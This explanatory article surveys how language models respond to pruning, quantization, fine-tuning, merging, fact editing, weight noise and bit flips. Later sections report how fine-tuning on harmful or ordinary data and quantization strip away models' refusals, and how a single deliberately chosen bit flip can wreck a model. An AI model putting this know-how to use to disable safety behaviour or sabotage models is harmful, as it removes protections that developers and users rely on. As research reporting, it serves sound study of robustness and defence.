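Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1989, instead estimates how much the loss would rise if each weight were set to zero. Under a quadratic approximation of the loss, the rise is ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ², where Hᵢᵢ is the curvature along that weight. Optimal Brain Surgeon extended this in 1993 by adjusting the remaining weights to compensate. SparseGPT applies the same idea to the output of one layer at a time, and scores each weight by the error that would remain after the other weights were adjusted. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, that error is only 19 per cent of the error without adjustment, because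 changing the other weight can make up for most of the lost output.

Wanda, the method that Sun and colleagues introduced, simplifies this by multiplying each weight's magnitude by the length of its input over a sample of text:

score = |w| · ‖x‖

If we ignore correlations between inputs, the square of this score is the error that removing the weight causes in the layer's output. Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights separately for each output unit, so that no unit loses too many. It leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

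The table gives perplexities with half of all weights removed. The 2:4 pattern requires at least two zeros in every four neighbouring weights, which some graphics processors can use to run faster.

| Model | Pattern | Unpruned | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Free | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-65B | Free | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Free | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
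| LLaMA-7B | 2:4 | 5.68 | 42.13 | 11.00 | 11.53 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 2:4 | 3.12 | 6.33 | 5.40 | 5.16 |

Wanda does about as well as SparseGPT without adjusting the remaining weights to compensate for the ones it removes, so at this level most of the benefit comes from choosing the right weights. Magnitude pruning's perplexity falls from 17.29 to 8.86 if it compares only weights that share an input, because the size of the input then doesn't affect their ranking. Compensation becomes important at 70 per cent pruning, where it lowers Wanda's perplexity on LLaMA-7B from 84.5 to 29.7, but the model is badly damaged either way.

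Pruning does more damage than rounding for the same memory saved. Removing half of a 16-bit model's weights saves at most as much space as storing all of them in 8 bits, which usually does little harm. Pruning can also make a model modestly faster. With the 2:4 pattern, matrix multiplications in LLaMA-65B ran about 1.6 times as fast, and LLaMA-7B as a whole ran 1.24 times as fast. Retraining repairs some of the damage. After three days of training on four GPUs, the half-pruned LLaMA-7B reached a perplexity of 5.98 with no fixed pattern and 7.02 with the 2:4 pattern.

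Removing whole layers saves time on any hardware but loses more accuracy. In *PIP*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut about a fifth of the parameters from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. They removed the layers whose gradients changed least when small spelling edits altered the meaning of a text, such as "later" becoming "alter". The pruned models kept over 85 per cent of the original accuracy on average. This figure understates the loss, because guessing alone earns part of the score. If guessing scores 40 per cent and the original model scores 70, a pruned model that keeps 85 per cent of the original accuracy scores 59.5, which is a loss of about a third of the advantage over guessing.

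### The same average with different answers

Dutta and colleagues showed that a compressed model can score within a fraction of a point of the original on benchmarks even when many of its answers have changed. Developers often cite such close scores to describe the two models as practically equivalent. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) measured how common these changes are in 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals, which ranged from 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. In the median comparison, 12 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, about five times the typical change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right.

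Two compressed versions of the same model can have similar accuracy but solve different problems. Singh rounded Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits with GPTQ and with AWQ, and tested both versions on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their accuracies were 74.3 and 73.7 per cent, but 9.1 per cent of the problems were solved only by the GPTQ version and 8.5 per cent only by the AWQ version. Changing the sample of text used to calibrate the methods reversed their ranking in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark. A small gap measured with one sample is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

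Changed answers also determine how large a test must be. To show with the usual confidence that two models are within a margin m of each other, when a share p of answers changes, we need about

n ≈ 6.18 · p / m²

questions, even if the true difference is zero. With p = 0.177 and a margin of 2 points, this is about 2,730, nearly three times as many as Singh used. He also checked 16 published claims of equivalence, and none had set a margin in advance.

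Storing weights in 8 bits still changes some answers, but far fewer. *Chinese Decision* (2026), which introduces models that choose among listed options, compares 8-bit copies with the 16-bit originals on 307,900 decisions. Accuracy changed by at most 0.018 points, while between 948 and 1,240 answers changed in each direction. The copies and originals agreed least on questions that asked for a score, where neighbouring options often have similar probabilities.

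This fits the earlier account of margins, in which small errors change only the answers that were already close. Khan and T tested a consequence of that account by asking whether disagreement between an 8-bit copy of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a lower-precision copy reveals when the 8-bit answer is wrong. The 8-bit and 6-bit copies disagreed on 15.8 per cent of questions, despite their almost equal accuracy. This disagreement identified wrong answers about as well as the 8-bit copy's own uncertainty did, with the two signals scoring 0.684 and 0.682 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's uncertainty therefore already provides most of the information that the disagreement does.

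The affected examples also tend to be harder. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) trained 30 copies of each network, both unpruned and pruned, and looked for texts on which the majority answer of the pruned copies differed from that of the unpruned copies. They used BERT and an older recurrent network on four text classification tasks. With the pruning method that worked best overall, removing half of BERT's weights changed the majority answer for 5 per cent of sentence pairs in a test of logical inference and 10 per cent of film reviews. These texts were longer and contained more difficult words than the rest, and accuracy fell much more on them than it did on average.

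Part of that larger fall follows from how Tropeano and colleagues chose the texts. Two models that give different answers cannot both be right, so at least one of them always has low accuracy on a set of disagreements. They also report that these texts have an unusually large influence on training, but they measure influence by the distance between the network's prediction and the correct answer, which is largest for difficult texts. There is good evidence that compression harms difficult examples most, but weaker evidence that it harms the most valuable ones.

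Perplexity can also miss this kind of damage. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) describes a method that corrects 3-bit models separately for each language. Correcting only the lower half of a Llama model's layers improved perplexity more than correcting all of them in every language tested, but gave worse results on MMLU. Anyone compressing a model for a particular use should therefore compare its answers with the original model's on that use, including on the long texts, hard questions and languages where an average score can hide damage.

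## Why can models be fine-tuned, edited and merged without losing earlier abilities?

Fine-tuning, editing and merging change a model's weights deliberately, so developers cannot count on the cancellation that makes random noise harmless. Models usually keep their earlier abilities anyway, because the changes are small and the loss barely changes in most directions around a trained model. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7.6 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues measured a Euclidean distance of 26 between the chat model and its base model, or a root-mean-square change of about 0.0003 per parameter. Random noise with σ = 0.001 is more than three times as large and does little harm. But the change from base to chat model turned a text predictor into an assistant, so a small change in the right direction can have a large effect, including a harmful one.

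### Distance and curvature

Under the quadratic approximation, forgetting is half the squared distance moved times the curvature along the direction of the move. Suppose the loss on the original text has a curvature of 10 along one parameter and 0.1 along another, and a new task requires the two parameters to rise by 0.2 in total. The table compares two ways to achieve this rise.

| Change to the two parameters | Distance | Curvature along the change | Forgetting |
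|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.14 | 5.05 | 0.0505 |
| 0 and 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

Changing only the flat parameter requires a larger change but reduces forgetting by a factor of 25. A training method can therefore protect old abilities by keeping parameter changes small or by making them mostly in flat directions.

A small learning rate keeps the weights close to their starting values. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the Alpaca instructions, the weights moved 0.25 at a learning rate of 0.000003 and 3.14 at 0.00001, so roughly tripling the rate moved them about 13 times as far. If the curvature were the same in both cases, forgetting would grow with the square of the distance, or about 160-fold. Springer and colleagues also found that higher fine-tuning rates did more damage to performance on the pretraining text, but they point out that limiting the size of the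 change also limits what the model can learn.

LoRA, which trains a small correction to each frozen weight matrix, mainly restricts the direction of the change. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank-16 correction is the product of two thin matrices containing 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Its output depends on only 16 combinations of the inputs. An input pointing in a random direction has about 0.4 per cent of its squared length in those combinations, so the correction barely affects it. But LoRA does not limit the size of the numbers in the thin matrices, and real inputs do not point in random directions. Gröger and colleagues found that most of LoRA's benefit comes from a constant shift, which also affects inputs from old tasks. LoRA therefore leaves fewer ways for a model to forget but does not prevent forgetting.

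Penalties on important weights steer the change more directly. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, adds this term to the fine-tuning loss:

(c/2) × ( F₁Δ₁² + F₂Δ₂² + … )

Here Δ₁ is the change in the first parameter, F₁ is an estimate of the old loss's curvature along it, and c sets the strength of the penalty. With curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the penalty is smallest when 99 per cent of the total rise of 0.2 is in the flat parameter. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies a similar penalty to LoRA's corrections. The weights with high curvature barely changed, and the flat ones could change enough for the model to learn the new task. Watts and colleagues found that EWC worked better still on models whose pretraining had favoured low curvature.

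### Averaging models with the same parent

Merging combines several fine-tuned models into one by arithmetic on their weights. The simplest way is to average them. Another common method, task arithmetic, starts from the parent's weights θ₀ and adds each model's change:

θ(merged) = θ₀ + (θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₀) + …

Averaging works when the straight path between the models has low loss. The points on this path are the mixtures (1 − t)·θ₁ + t·θ₂, with t running from 0 to 1, and the average is the midpoint. If the loss is quadratic along the path and D is the difference between the two models,

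loss at the midpoint = average of the two losses − ⅛ DᵀHD

so wherever the curvature along D is positive, the midpoint is better than the two models' average. Models fine-tuned from one parent often meet these conditions because they stay close together. Two models that have each moved 3.14 from their parent can be at most 6.28 apart.

Averaging fine-tuned models also reduces forgetting. Suppose two changes do not interact, and each raises the old loss by f, in proportion to the square of its length. Averaging halves the length of each change, so each raises the old loss by f/4, for a total of f/2. However, averaging also halves each useful change. If a task's loss forms a quadratic bowl with its lowest point at the fine-tuned model, half the change gives 75 per cent of the improvement. With ten models, a tenth of the change gives 19 per cent. Task arithmetic adds the changes at full length,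 though many users scale the sum down. At full length, the two changes in this example raise the old loss by 2f, and the increase would be larger if both moved the parameters in the same direction of steeply rising loss.

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged fine-tuned versions of four language models. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama, task arithmetic beat the base model in only 20 per cent of two-model merges, and the average merged pair scored slightly below the base. Task arithmetic beat the base in 80 per cent of four-model merges and in every merge of six or more. For three of the four base models, merging four or more versions reliably beat the best single version. Two more elaborate methods, TIES-Merging and Model Stock, scored close to the base model.

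Fine-tuned models may share some useful changes, which would survive when the models' changes are added together, while changes peculiar to one model would partly cancel. This would explain why larger merges did better, but the quadratic picture does not predict it. That picture is better at explaining why merging does little harm than why it helps. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) still describes the reasons for merging's success as poorly understood.

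### Averaging models with different parents

Networks trained from different random starting weights usually cannot be averaged directly, because the same feature may be in a different unit in each network. For example, swapping the hidden units of the two-word network leaves its function unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped weights gives both units a weight of zero on x₁. For inputs of 4 and −2, A's logit is 1.5 higher than the other word's in each version, but both logits are zero in the averaged network. The loss is therefore low at both ends of the straight path between the two versions and high in the middle.

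Matching the units first solves this problem:

1. Run the same examples through both networks and record the output of every unit.
2. Pair each unit in one network with a unit in the other so that the total correlation between partners is as high as possible.
3. Reorder the second network's units to match, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it. This leaves the network's function unchanged.
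4. Average the weights.

In the example, this swaps the two units back, so the average is the original network. The 2022 paper *Git Re-Basin* popularized this kind of matching. As Chen and colleagues note, a transformer's queries and keys can also be rotated without changing the output, so matching individual units may not be enough to align two transformers. Reordering units also can't help if one network has learned a feature that the other lacks.

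Models fine-tuned from the same parent rarely need their units matched, because the units have hardly changed. The longer Alpaca run moved a typical weight by about 0.00004. By contrast, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Chen and colleagues treat as separately pretrained, are 1,821 apart, or about 0.02 per parameter, which is as large as a typical weight.

### Changing one fact

Someone who wants to correct a single fact can edit one matrix instead of fine-tuning the whole model. The most widely used methods follow an approach called locate-then-edit. They target a matrix W in the middle layers, where the input k acts roughly as a key for a subject, such as a town, and the output Wk acts as the information stored under it. The editor searches for an output v that would make the model give the new answer, then changes W so that k produces v. If r = v − Wk is the required correction and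 C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, the change that disturbs other outputs least is

ΔW = r·(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This matrix has rank one. The factor C⁻¹ keeps the change small along directions that ordinary inputs often use, where changes strongly affect the layer's output.

A single edit hardly affects other facts. If keys pointed in all directions equally often, an unrelated key of the same length whose cosine with k is 0.01 would receive 1 per cent of the correction. But over 10,000 edits, side effects of this size with random signs would typically add up to √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, as large as a deliberate edit.

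Experiments on long sequences of edits show this kind of damage. *HiEdit* (2026) compared several editors on Llama-3-8B with up to 20,000 edits. In its example cases, the competing methods often produced broken text or lost their edits, especially the early ones. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) found that the edited matrix grew abnormally large as MEMIT, a standard editor, broke down. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that repeated edits distort the directions in which the original matrix acts most strongly, and that general abilities depend on these directions.

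*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that making 10,000 edits still works when they are calculated together, but making them one at a time does much worse, so the number of facts is not itself the problem. A joint calculation can find weights that satisfy all the edits, whereas a later single edit may undo an earlier one. The paper also derives a one-at-a-time method that gives exactly the same weights as the joint calculation.

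Other remedies limit how far edits move the model or how much they interfere with each other. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* rescales each new output v to the length it would have in the original model. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that the editing methods that keep working over long sequences of edits all normalize their updates using running statistics, and that they collapse immediately without this step. In their analysis, combining normalization with a penalty on large changes makes successive updates nearly perpendicular and keeps their length bounded.

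*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* reports no clear decline over sequences of 19,086 and 20,877 edits, and says no other method it tested achieved this. *HiEdit*, which chooses different layers for different facts, reports good results after 20,000 edits. Both results come from the methods' own developers. They show that very long sequences of edits are now possible, but not which method is best.

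### Does fine-tuning act like random noise?

Chen and colleagues compared random noise with three kinds of fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-7B. For each kind, they rescaled the resulting weight change to the length of Gaussian noise and measured benchmark scores at points along that direction.

When the parameters moved toward a long-context version of the model, scores held over about the same distance as with random noise before collapsing. The researchers treat this change as training on data close to the original. In the direction of fine-tuning on Alpaca, whose data differ more from the original, scores held over a shorter distance and then fell more steeply. Training on harmful data quickly removed the model's safety behaviour, but its scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge held.

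This comparison covers one model and one example of each kind of training, so the ranking might differ in other cases. The result for harmful data also conflicts with Chen and colleagues' claim that training on such data moves the parameters in nearly the worst direction. The worst direction they found destroyed every ability at the smallest step, whereas training on harmful data mainly damaged one.

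Data that isn't openly harmful can also have this effect. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca raised its rate of harmful responses from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. They also compared the gradients from examples of secure and insecure code. Other researchers had found that training on the insecure examples makes models misbehave on unrelated questions. General knowledge was preserved equally well when the parameters moved in either gradient direction, but refusals failed much sooner in the insecure one.

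Distance alone cannot explain these differences. Chen and colleagues use noise with σ = 0.003 as the size of the safety basin. In this model, that noise has a length of about 260. They conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin because it moves the weights less than that. But in one of their own examples, DeepSeek's training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers from its larger R1 model moved the weights 359. More importantly, a run on harmful data moved the weights only 0.071, so by this test it is well inside the basin too. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) instead summarizes Peng and colleagues' work as showing that fine-tuning moves the weights out of the safety basin. The two descriptions are compatible because a basin can extend 260 in nearly every direction and still have an edge very close by in a few.

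A model can therefore tolerate small parameter changes in general but still lose one behaviour easily. A stable average score after fine-tuning is weak evidence that refusals are intact, so developers need to test them separately. Protecting a few important weights may not be enough to prevent the loss. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* cites two earlier studies in which freezing the parameters that seemed most important for safety did not preserve it during fine-tuning.

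### Refusals under noise and rounding

Chen and colleagues found that refusals tolerated about as much random noise in the weights as general knowledge did in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but much less in the Mistral model. Results also depend on how researchers count refusals. Peng and colleagues found that a base model seemed to become safer when they gave it a chat model's template, but it was only repeating the template's instructions, which contained words that their keyword detector counted as a refusal.

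Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added noise to the activations instead of the weights. Noise in a layer's weights also disturbs its outputs, but that disturbance depends on the input, whereas Shahani and Scheutz drew new noise at every step. Harmful responses increased by up to 27 per cent, and most of the models they tested were affected. Larger models were not consistently more resistant, since the 7-billion-parameter Gemma was less resistant than the 2-billion one. They chose noise levels at which the score had clearly changed but the text was still readable, so the experiment shows that such levels exist in many models, not that refusals usually fail first. They found no such level in Qwen2.5, which went straight from coherent refusals to nonsense or silence. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that refusals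 in Qwen2.5-7B are about as robust as its general knowledge.

Rounding can weaken refusals more than its effect on other scores would suggest. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined 51 combinations of model and precision, using six models with up to 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. The table shows their changes in percentage points, with quality measured by similarity to reference texts.

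| Model | Method | Text quality | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

Rounding is unlikely to improve a model's writing by 8 points, so the higher quality score probably reflects a change in style or length. That weakens the claim that quality held. When an AI model judged the answers, the largest drops in refusals were somewhat smaller, at 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. A second AI judge confirmed all nine cases, but no human checked the labels.

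The number of bits does not explain these losses, because a common 4-bit format from the GGUF family changed refusals by less than 3 points in all six models, according to the AI judge. GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to estimate which errors matter. If the sample contains no requests that the model should refuse, directions that matter for refusals may look flat, and the method may put its errors there. Kadadekar found that neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests received 1.39 times as much rounding error as others. But this was true whether or not refusals collapsed, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

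In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) found a smaller effect in larger models. They quantized five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPTQ with sample text from Wikipedia, and tested them on 450 harmful medical requests. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell by 17.8 per cent of its original value, while its accuracy on three medical tests fell by at most 1.7 per cent. One of those accuracy scores was only slightly above guessing, so it had little room to fall. The medical model Meditron-7B lost 28.3 per cent of its refusals, a drop of 13 from only about 46.

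Other evidence on how quantization affects safety is mixed. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), quantization can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) concludes from earlier work that rounding a finished model has no consistent effect on safety, while training that accounts for the rounding tends to harm it. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites an experiment in which quantized models recovered up to 83 per cent of the sensitive information that earlier training had deliberately removed.

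### A guarantee for any fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee that holds for every direction, including the worst. They use randomized smoothing, a technique for proving that a classifier resists small changes to its input, and apply it to the weights. Take a score between 0 and 1 and average it over many copies of the model with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. After fine-tuning has moved the weights by some distance, the new average satisfies

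score after ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(score before) − distance/σ )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below x.

Suppose a flat boundary in parameter space separates models that refuse harmful requests from models that comply. If the original weights are on the refusing side, 1.28σ from the boundary, 10 per cent of the noisy copies land beyond it, so the score, which is the share of copies that refuse, is 0.9. Moving the weights 1.28σ straight towards the boundary puts them on it, and the score falls to 0.5. By the theorem, no score can fall faster than this.

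Chen and colleagues apply it to refusals in Qwen2.5-7B with σ = 0.003 and a starting score of 0.9. The score is then certain to stay above 0.5 only for moves shorter than

1.28 × 0.003 ≈ 0.004

The noise vector is about 260 long, or 68,000 times the guaranteed distance. The guaranteed distance is so much shorter because it depends only on the noise's component towards the boundary, which has a typical size of σ however many parameters the model has.

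All the fine-tuning runs that Chen and colleagues measured fall outside this range. The shortest run covered a distance of 0.071, where the theorem guarantees a score of only about 10⁻¹¹¹. The Alpaca run covered 3.14, and a guarantee at that distance would need a basin with σ = 2.45, more than 100 times the size of a typical weight. Chen and colleagues list the guaranteed distance as 0.01 instead of 0.004, but this would require a starting score of 0.9996. Even a model that succeeded in all of 100,000 noisy trials would have a guaranteed distance of only about 0.012. One passage of the paper gives σ as 0.03, which would raise the distance to 0.038, still about half the length of the shortest run.

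Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose and reply that ordinary fine-tuning does not follow the worst direction. Most models probably keep their abilities for that reason, rather than because of the theorem's guarantee. Chen and colleagues also expect larger models to have better guarantees because their basins are wider. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has a basin nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion one, which would extend the guarantee to about 0.008. To cover even the run of 0.071, the basin would have to be about 18 times as wide as the 7-billion model's.

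## Which small changes break a network, and what do hardware faults do?

Changing a single parameter, or even one bit of it, can ruin a model that tolerates noise on every parameter. One reason is that flipping a stored bit can turn an ordinary weight into an enormous one. Another is that a few weights are so important that changing just one of them by an ordinary amount ruins the model.

### One bit can be a huge change

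In a bfloat16 weight of 0.02, flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the value by about 0.6 per cent, while flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, give a rule that covers all the exponent bits. Number them from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest). Flipping bit j multiplies the value by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1, as long as the result is finite. The stored exponent of 0.02 is 01111001, which gives these results:

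| Flipped bit | Old bit | Effect | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 | Reverses the sign | −0.02 |
| Exponent, bit 7 | 0 | × 2¹²⁸ | 7 × 10³⁶ |
| Exponent, bits 6 to 4 | 1 | ÷ 65,536 or more | Almost 0 |
| Exponent, bit 3 | 1 | ÷ 256 | 0.00008 |
| Exponent, bit 2 | 0 | × 16 | 0.32 |
| Exponent, bit 1 | 0 | × 4 | 0.08 |
| Exponent, bit 0 | 1 | ÷ 2 | 0.01 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0 | Adds 0.008 | 0.028 |
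| Lowest mantissa bit | 0 | Adds 0.0001 | 0.0201 |

Fifteen of the sixteen possible flips leave the weight between −0.02 and 0.32. Several reduce it almost to zero, which, like pruning one weight, is usually harmless. The remaining flip, of the highest exponent bit, makes the weight enormous. Normalization then squares numbers of around 10³⁶, which overflows even float32, so the model's output usually becomes meaningless. For a weight between 1 and 2, the same flip produces infinity or NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined result).

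Float16, an older 16-bit format, has only five exponent bits, so flipping the highest one from 0 to 1 multiplies a small weight by 65,536. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) gives the example of 0.5 becoming 32,768.

The int8 format limits the damage much more. It stores each weight as a whole number q and multiplies it by a scale that many weights share:

weight = scale × q, where q = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + … + 1·b₀

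If the largest weight in a matrix is 0.1, the scale is 0.1/127 ≈ 0.00079, and a weight of 0.02 is stored as the integer q = 25. Flipping the lowest bit changes q to 24, which changes the weight by about 4 per cent. Flipping the highest bit changes q to −103 and the weight to −0.081. A single bit flip in q can move a weight by at most 128 steps, about the size of the largest weight in the matrix. If the matrix has an outlier of 1.0, 0.02 is stored as q = 3, and flipping the highest bit changes the weight to −0.98. The scale is itself a floating-point number, so a fault in it can enlarge every weight that uses it.

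### Super weights

Changing certain weights can ruin a model even if the change doesn't make them large. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in Llama-7B, which they call a super weight, to zero and compared the result with zeroing 7,000 of the largest other weights. The table gives average accuracy (%) on seven tests and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

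| Change to Llama-7B | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1 | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2 | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, its main effect restored | 50.1 | 721 |

The damaged model could no longer write sensible text, but it still scored about 40 per cent on two tests with four options per question, where guessing would score about 25 per cent. Yu and colleagues describe its accuracy as guessing, which is slightly too strong.

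The super weight has a large effect because its input is unusually large. It sits in an early layer, in the matrix that produces the output of a feed-forward block (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately). The block multiplies two intermediate values to produce this input, which the super weight turns into a large output. If the input were 1,000 and the weight 0.8, for example, their product would add 800 to a sum whose other terms might come to about 1. Residual connections then carry this "super activation" through the rest of the network. It keeps the same size and position whatever the prompt, and setting the super weight to zero reduces it by 75 per cent.

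Among other effects, the super weight lowers the probability of very common words and punctuation. Removing it from Llama-7B made "the" about twice as probable and a comma about ten times as probable. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4 per cent, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0 per cent.

To measure how much of the damage came from the lost activation, Yu and colleagues restored it while leaving the weight at zero. They report that this recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, but two of the restored model's seven scores match the original model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On the other five tests, the restored model recovered about 31 per cent. The super weight also affects other tokens, so the single large activation explains only part of the weight's importance.

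Most of the models examined had no more than three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had the most, with six. The instruction-tuned versions had theirs in the same places as the base models.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test on ten models. For five of them, they used positions that the original authors had found by tracing the large activations, and all five models collapsed.

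| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | Infinite | 80.3 → 25.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | Infinite | 80.8 → 25.1 |

OLMo-7B kept most of its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, even though its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold. The model only has to give the correct answer a higher probability than the three other options, and it can still do this when it can no longer generate text.

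In the other five models (three Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B), Subramanian and colleagues set the two largest weights to zero instead, and this had no measurable effect. The largest weights in the Qwen model are about 1.2, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, so large magnitude alone does not identify a super weight.

They conclude that the effect is not universal, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. They did not trace the activations in those five models, so they may have removed the wrong weights. Llama-3.1-8B may well have super weights that they missed, because it is a close relative of Llama-3-8B, which collapsed when three other weights were removed.

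The distance a change moves a model's parameters does not predict this kind of damage. Setting two of OLMo-1B's weights to zero moves the model by at most 1.2, because neither weight is larger than about 0.83. Random noise with σ = 0.001 would move it by about 36. Importance is similarly concentrated in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these subnetworks are pivotal.

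### Random flips

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, measured how often accidental damage reaches a critical weight. They stored OPT-125M, a small open language model, in int8 and flipped each bit of its main weight matrices with a probability of 0.0003, or about 200,000 bits per trial. Perplexity ended near its normal value of about 25 in most of the 500 trials, but it exceeded 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst.

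Single flips caused the collapse in several of the bad trials. One of these flips raised perplexity to about 2,480 on its own. The flipped weight received an input that reached about 6, while most neighbouring inputs stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. Changing a weight by 0.1 therefore changes the output by up to 0.6 if the weight multiplies the large input, but by at most 0.02 for most of the others. Single flips in weights on a layer's most active input raised perplexity from 5.18 to about 21,800 in Llama-2-7B and from 6.13 to about 428,000 in Qwen2.5-7B.

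Averages hide this kind of failure because it is rare and extreme. Suppose that 474 of 500 trials end with a perplexity of 26 and the rest end with a perplexity of 1,000. The mean is 77, which matches none of the trials, and the median is 26, the same as if no trial had failed. Small experiments can miss the failures altogether, since at this failure rate of 5.2 per cent, there is a 59 per cent chance that ten trials will include no failure. The useful figures are therefore the failure rate and the worst case.

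Very few critical bits can produce such a failure rate. If flipping any one of them could ruin OPT-125M, about 180 among 680 million would be enough, because the chance of at least one flipping would be 1 − 0.9997¹⁸⁰, or about 5 per cent.

Larger models do not reliably tolerate errors better. In 1,000 trials at the same error rate, perplexity rose above 100 in 0.2 per cent of cases for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 0.1 per cent for both Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, and 3.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

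These are stress tests that flip nearly 16 million bits per trial in the 7-billion-parameter models. By the same reasoning as before, Qwen2.5-7B would need only about 115 critical bits among 52 billion, so one random flip would have about a 1 in 450 million chance of hitting one. In bfloat16, one random flip in sixteen hits a weight's highest exponent bit. An int8 model is therefore much safer from a single accidental flip in its main weights, although this comparison leaves out the scales and other values it keeps in floating point.

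### Deliberate flips

A deliberately chosen bit flip can do far more damage than a random one. Guo and colleagues tested seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In bfloat16, one chosen flip was always enough to push accuracy below chance, even though the changed weight had to stay within the normal range for its layer. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 71 per cent to zero. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the damaged model had probably stopped giving valid answers.

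They describe the attack as needing only a single flip in both formats, but in int8 one flip was enough in only 11 of 14 combinations of model and test. The other three took three to seven flips. When the flip could also fall on the few values that an int8 model keeps in floating point, one was again always enough. Each accuracy figure comes from 100 questions and is the most damaging result of three runs.

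Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, tested less extreme cases in int8. They used five existing methods to choose 320 bit flips for each of three models and tried each flip separately. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at least a tenth of its original value for 123 of the flips in Mistral-7B, 85 in Llama-2-7B and only 5 in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers suspect that differences in activation outliers explain part of this variation but have not tested this. The same flips also damaged vision-language models that other developers had built on these three.

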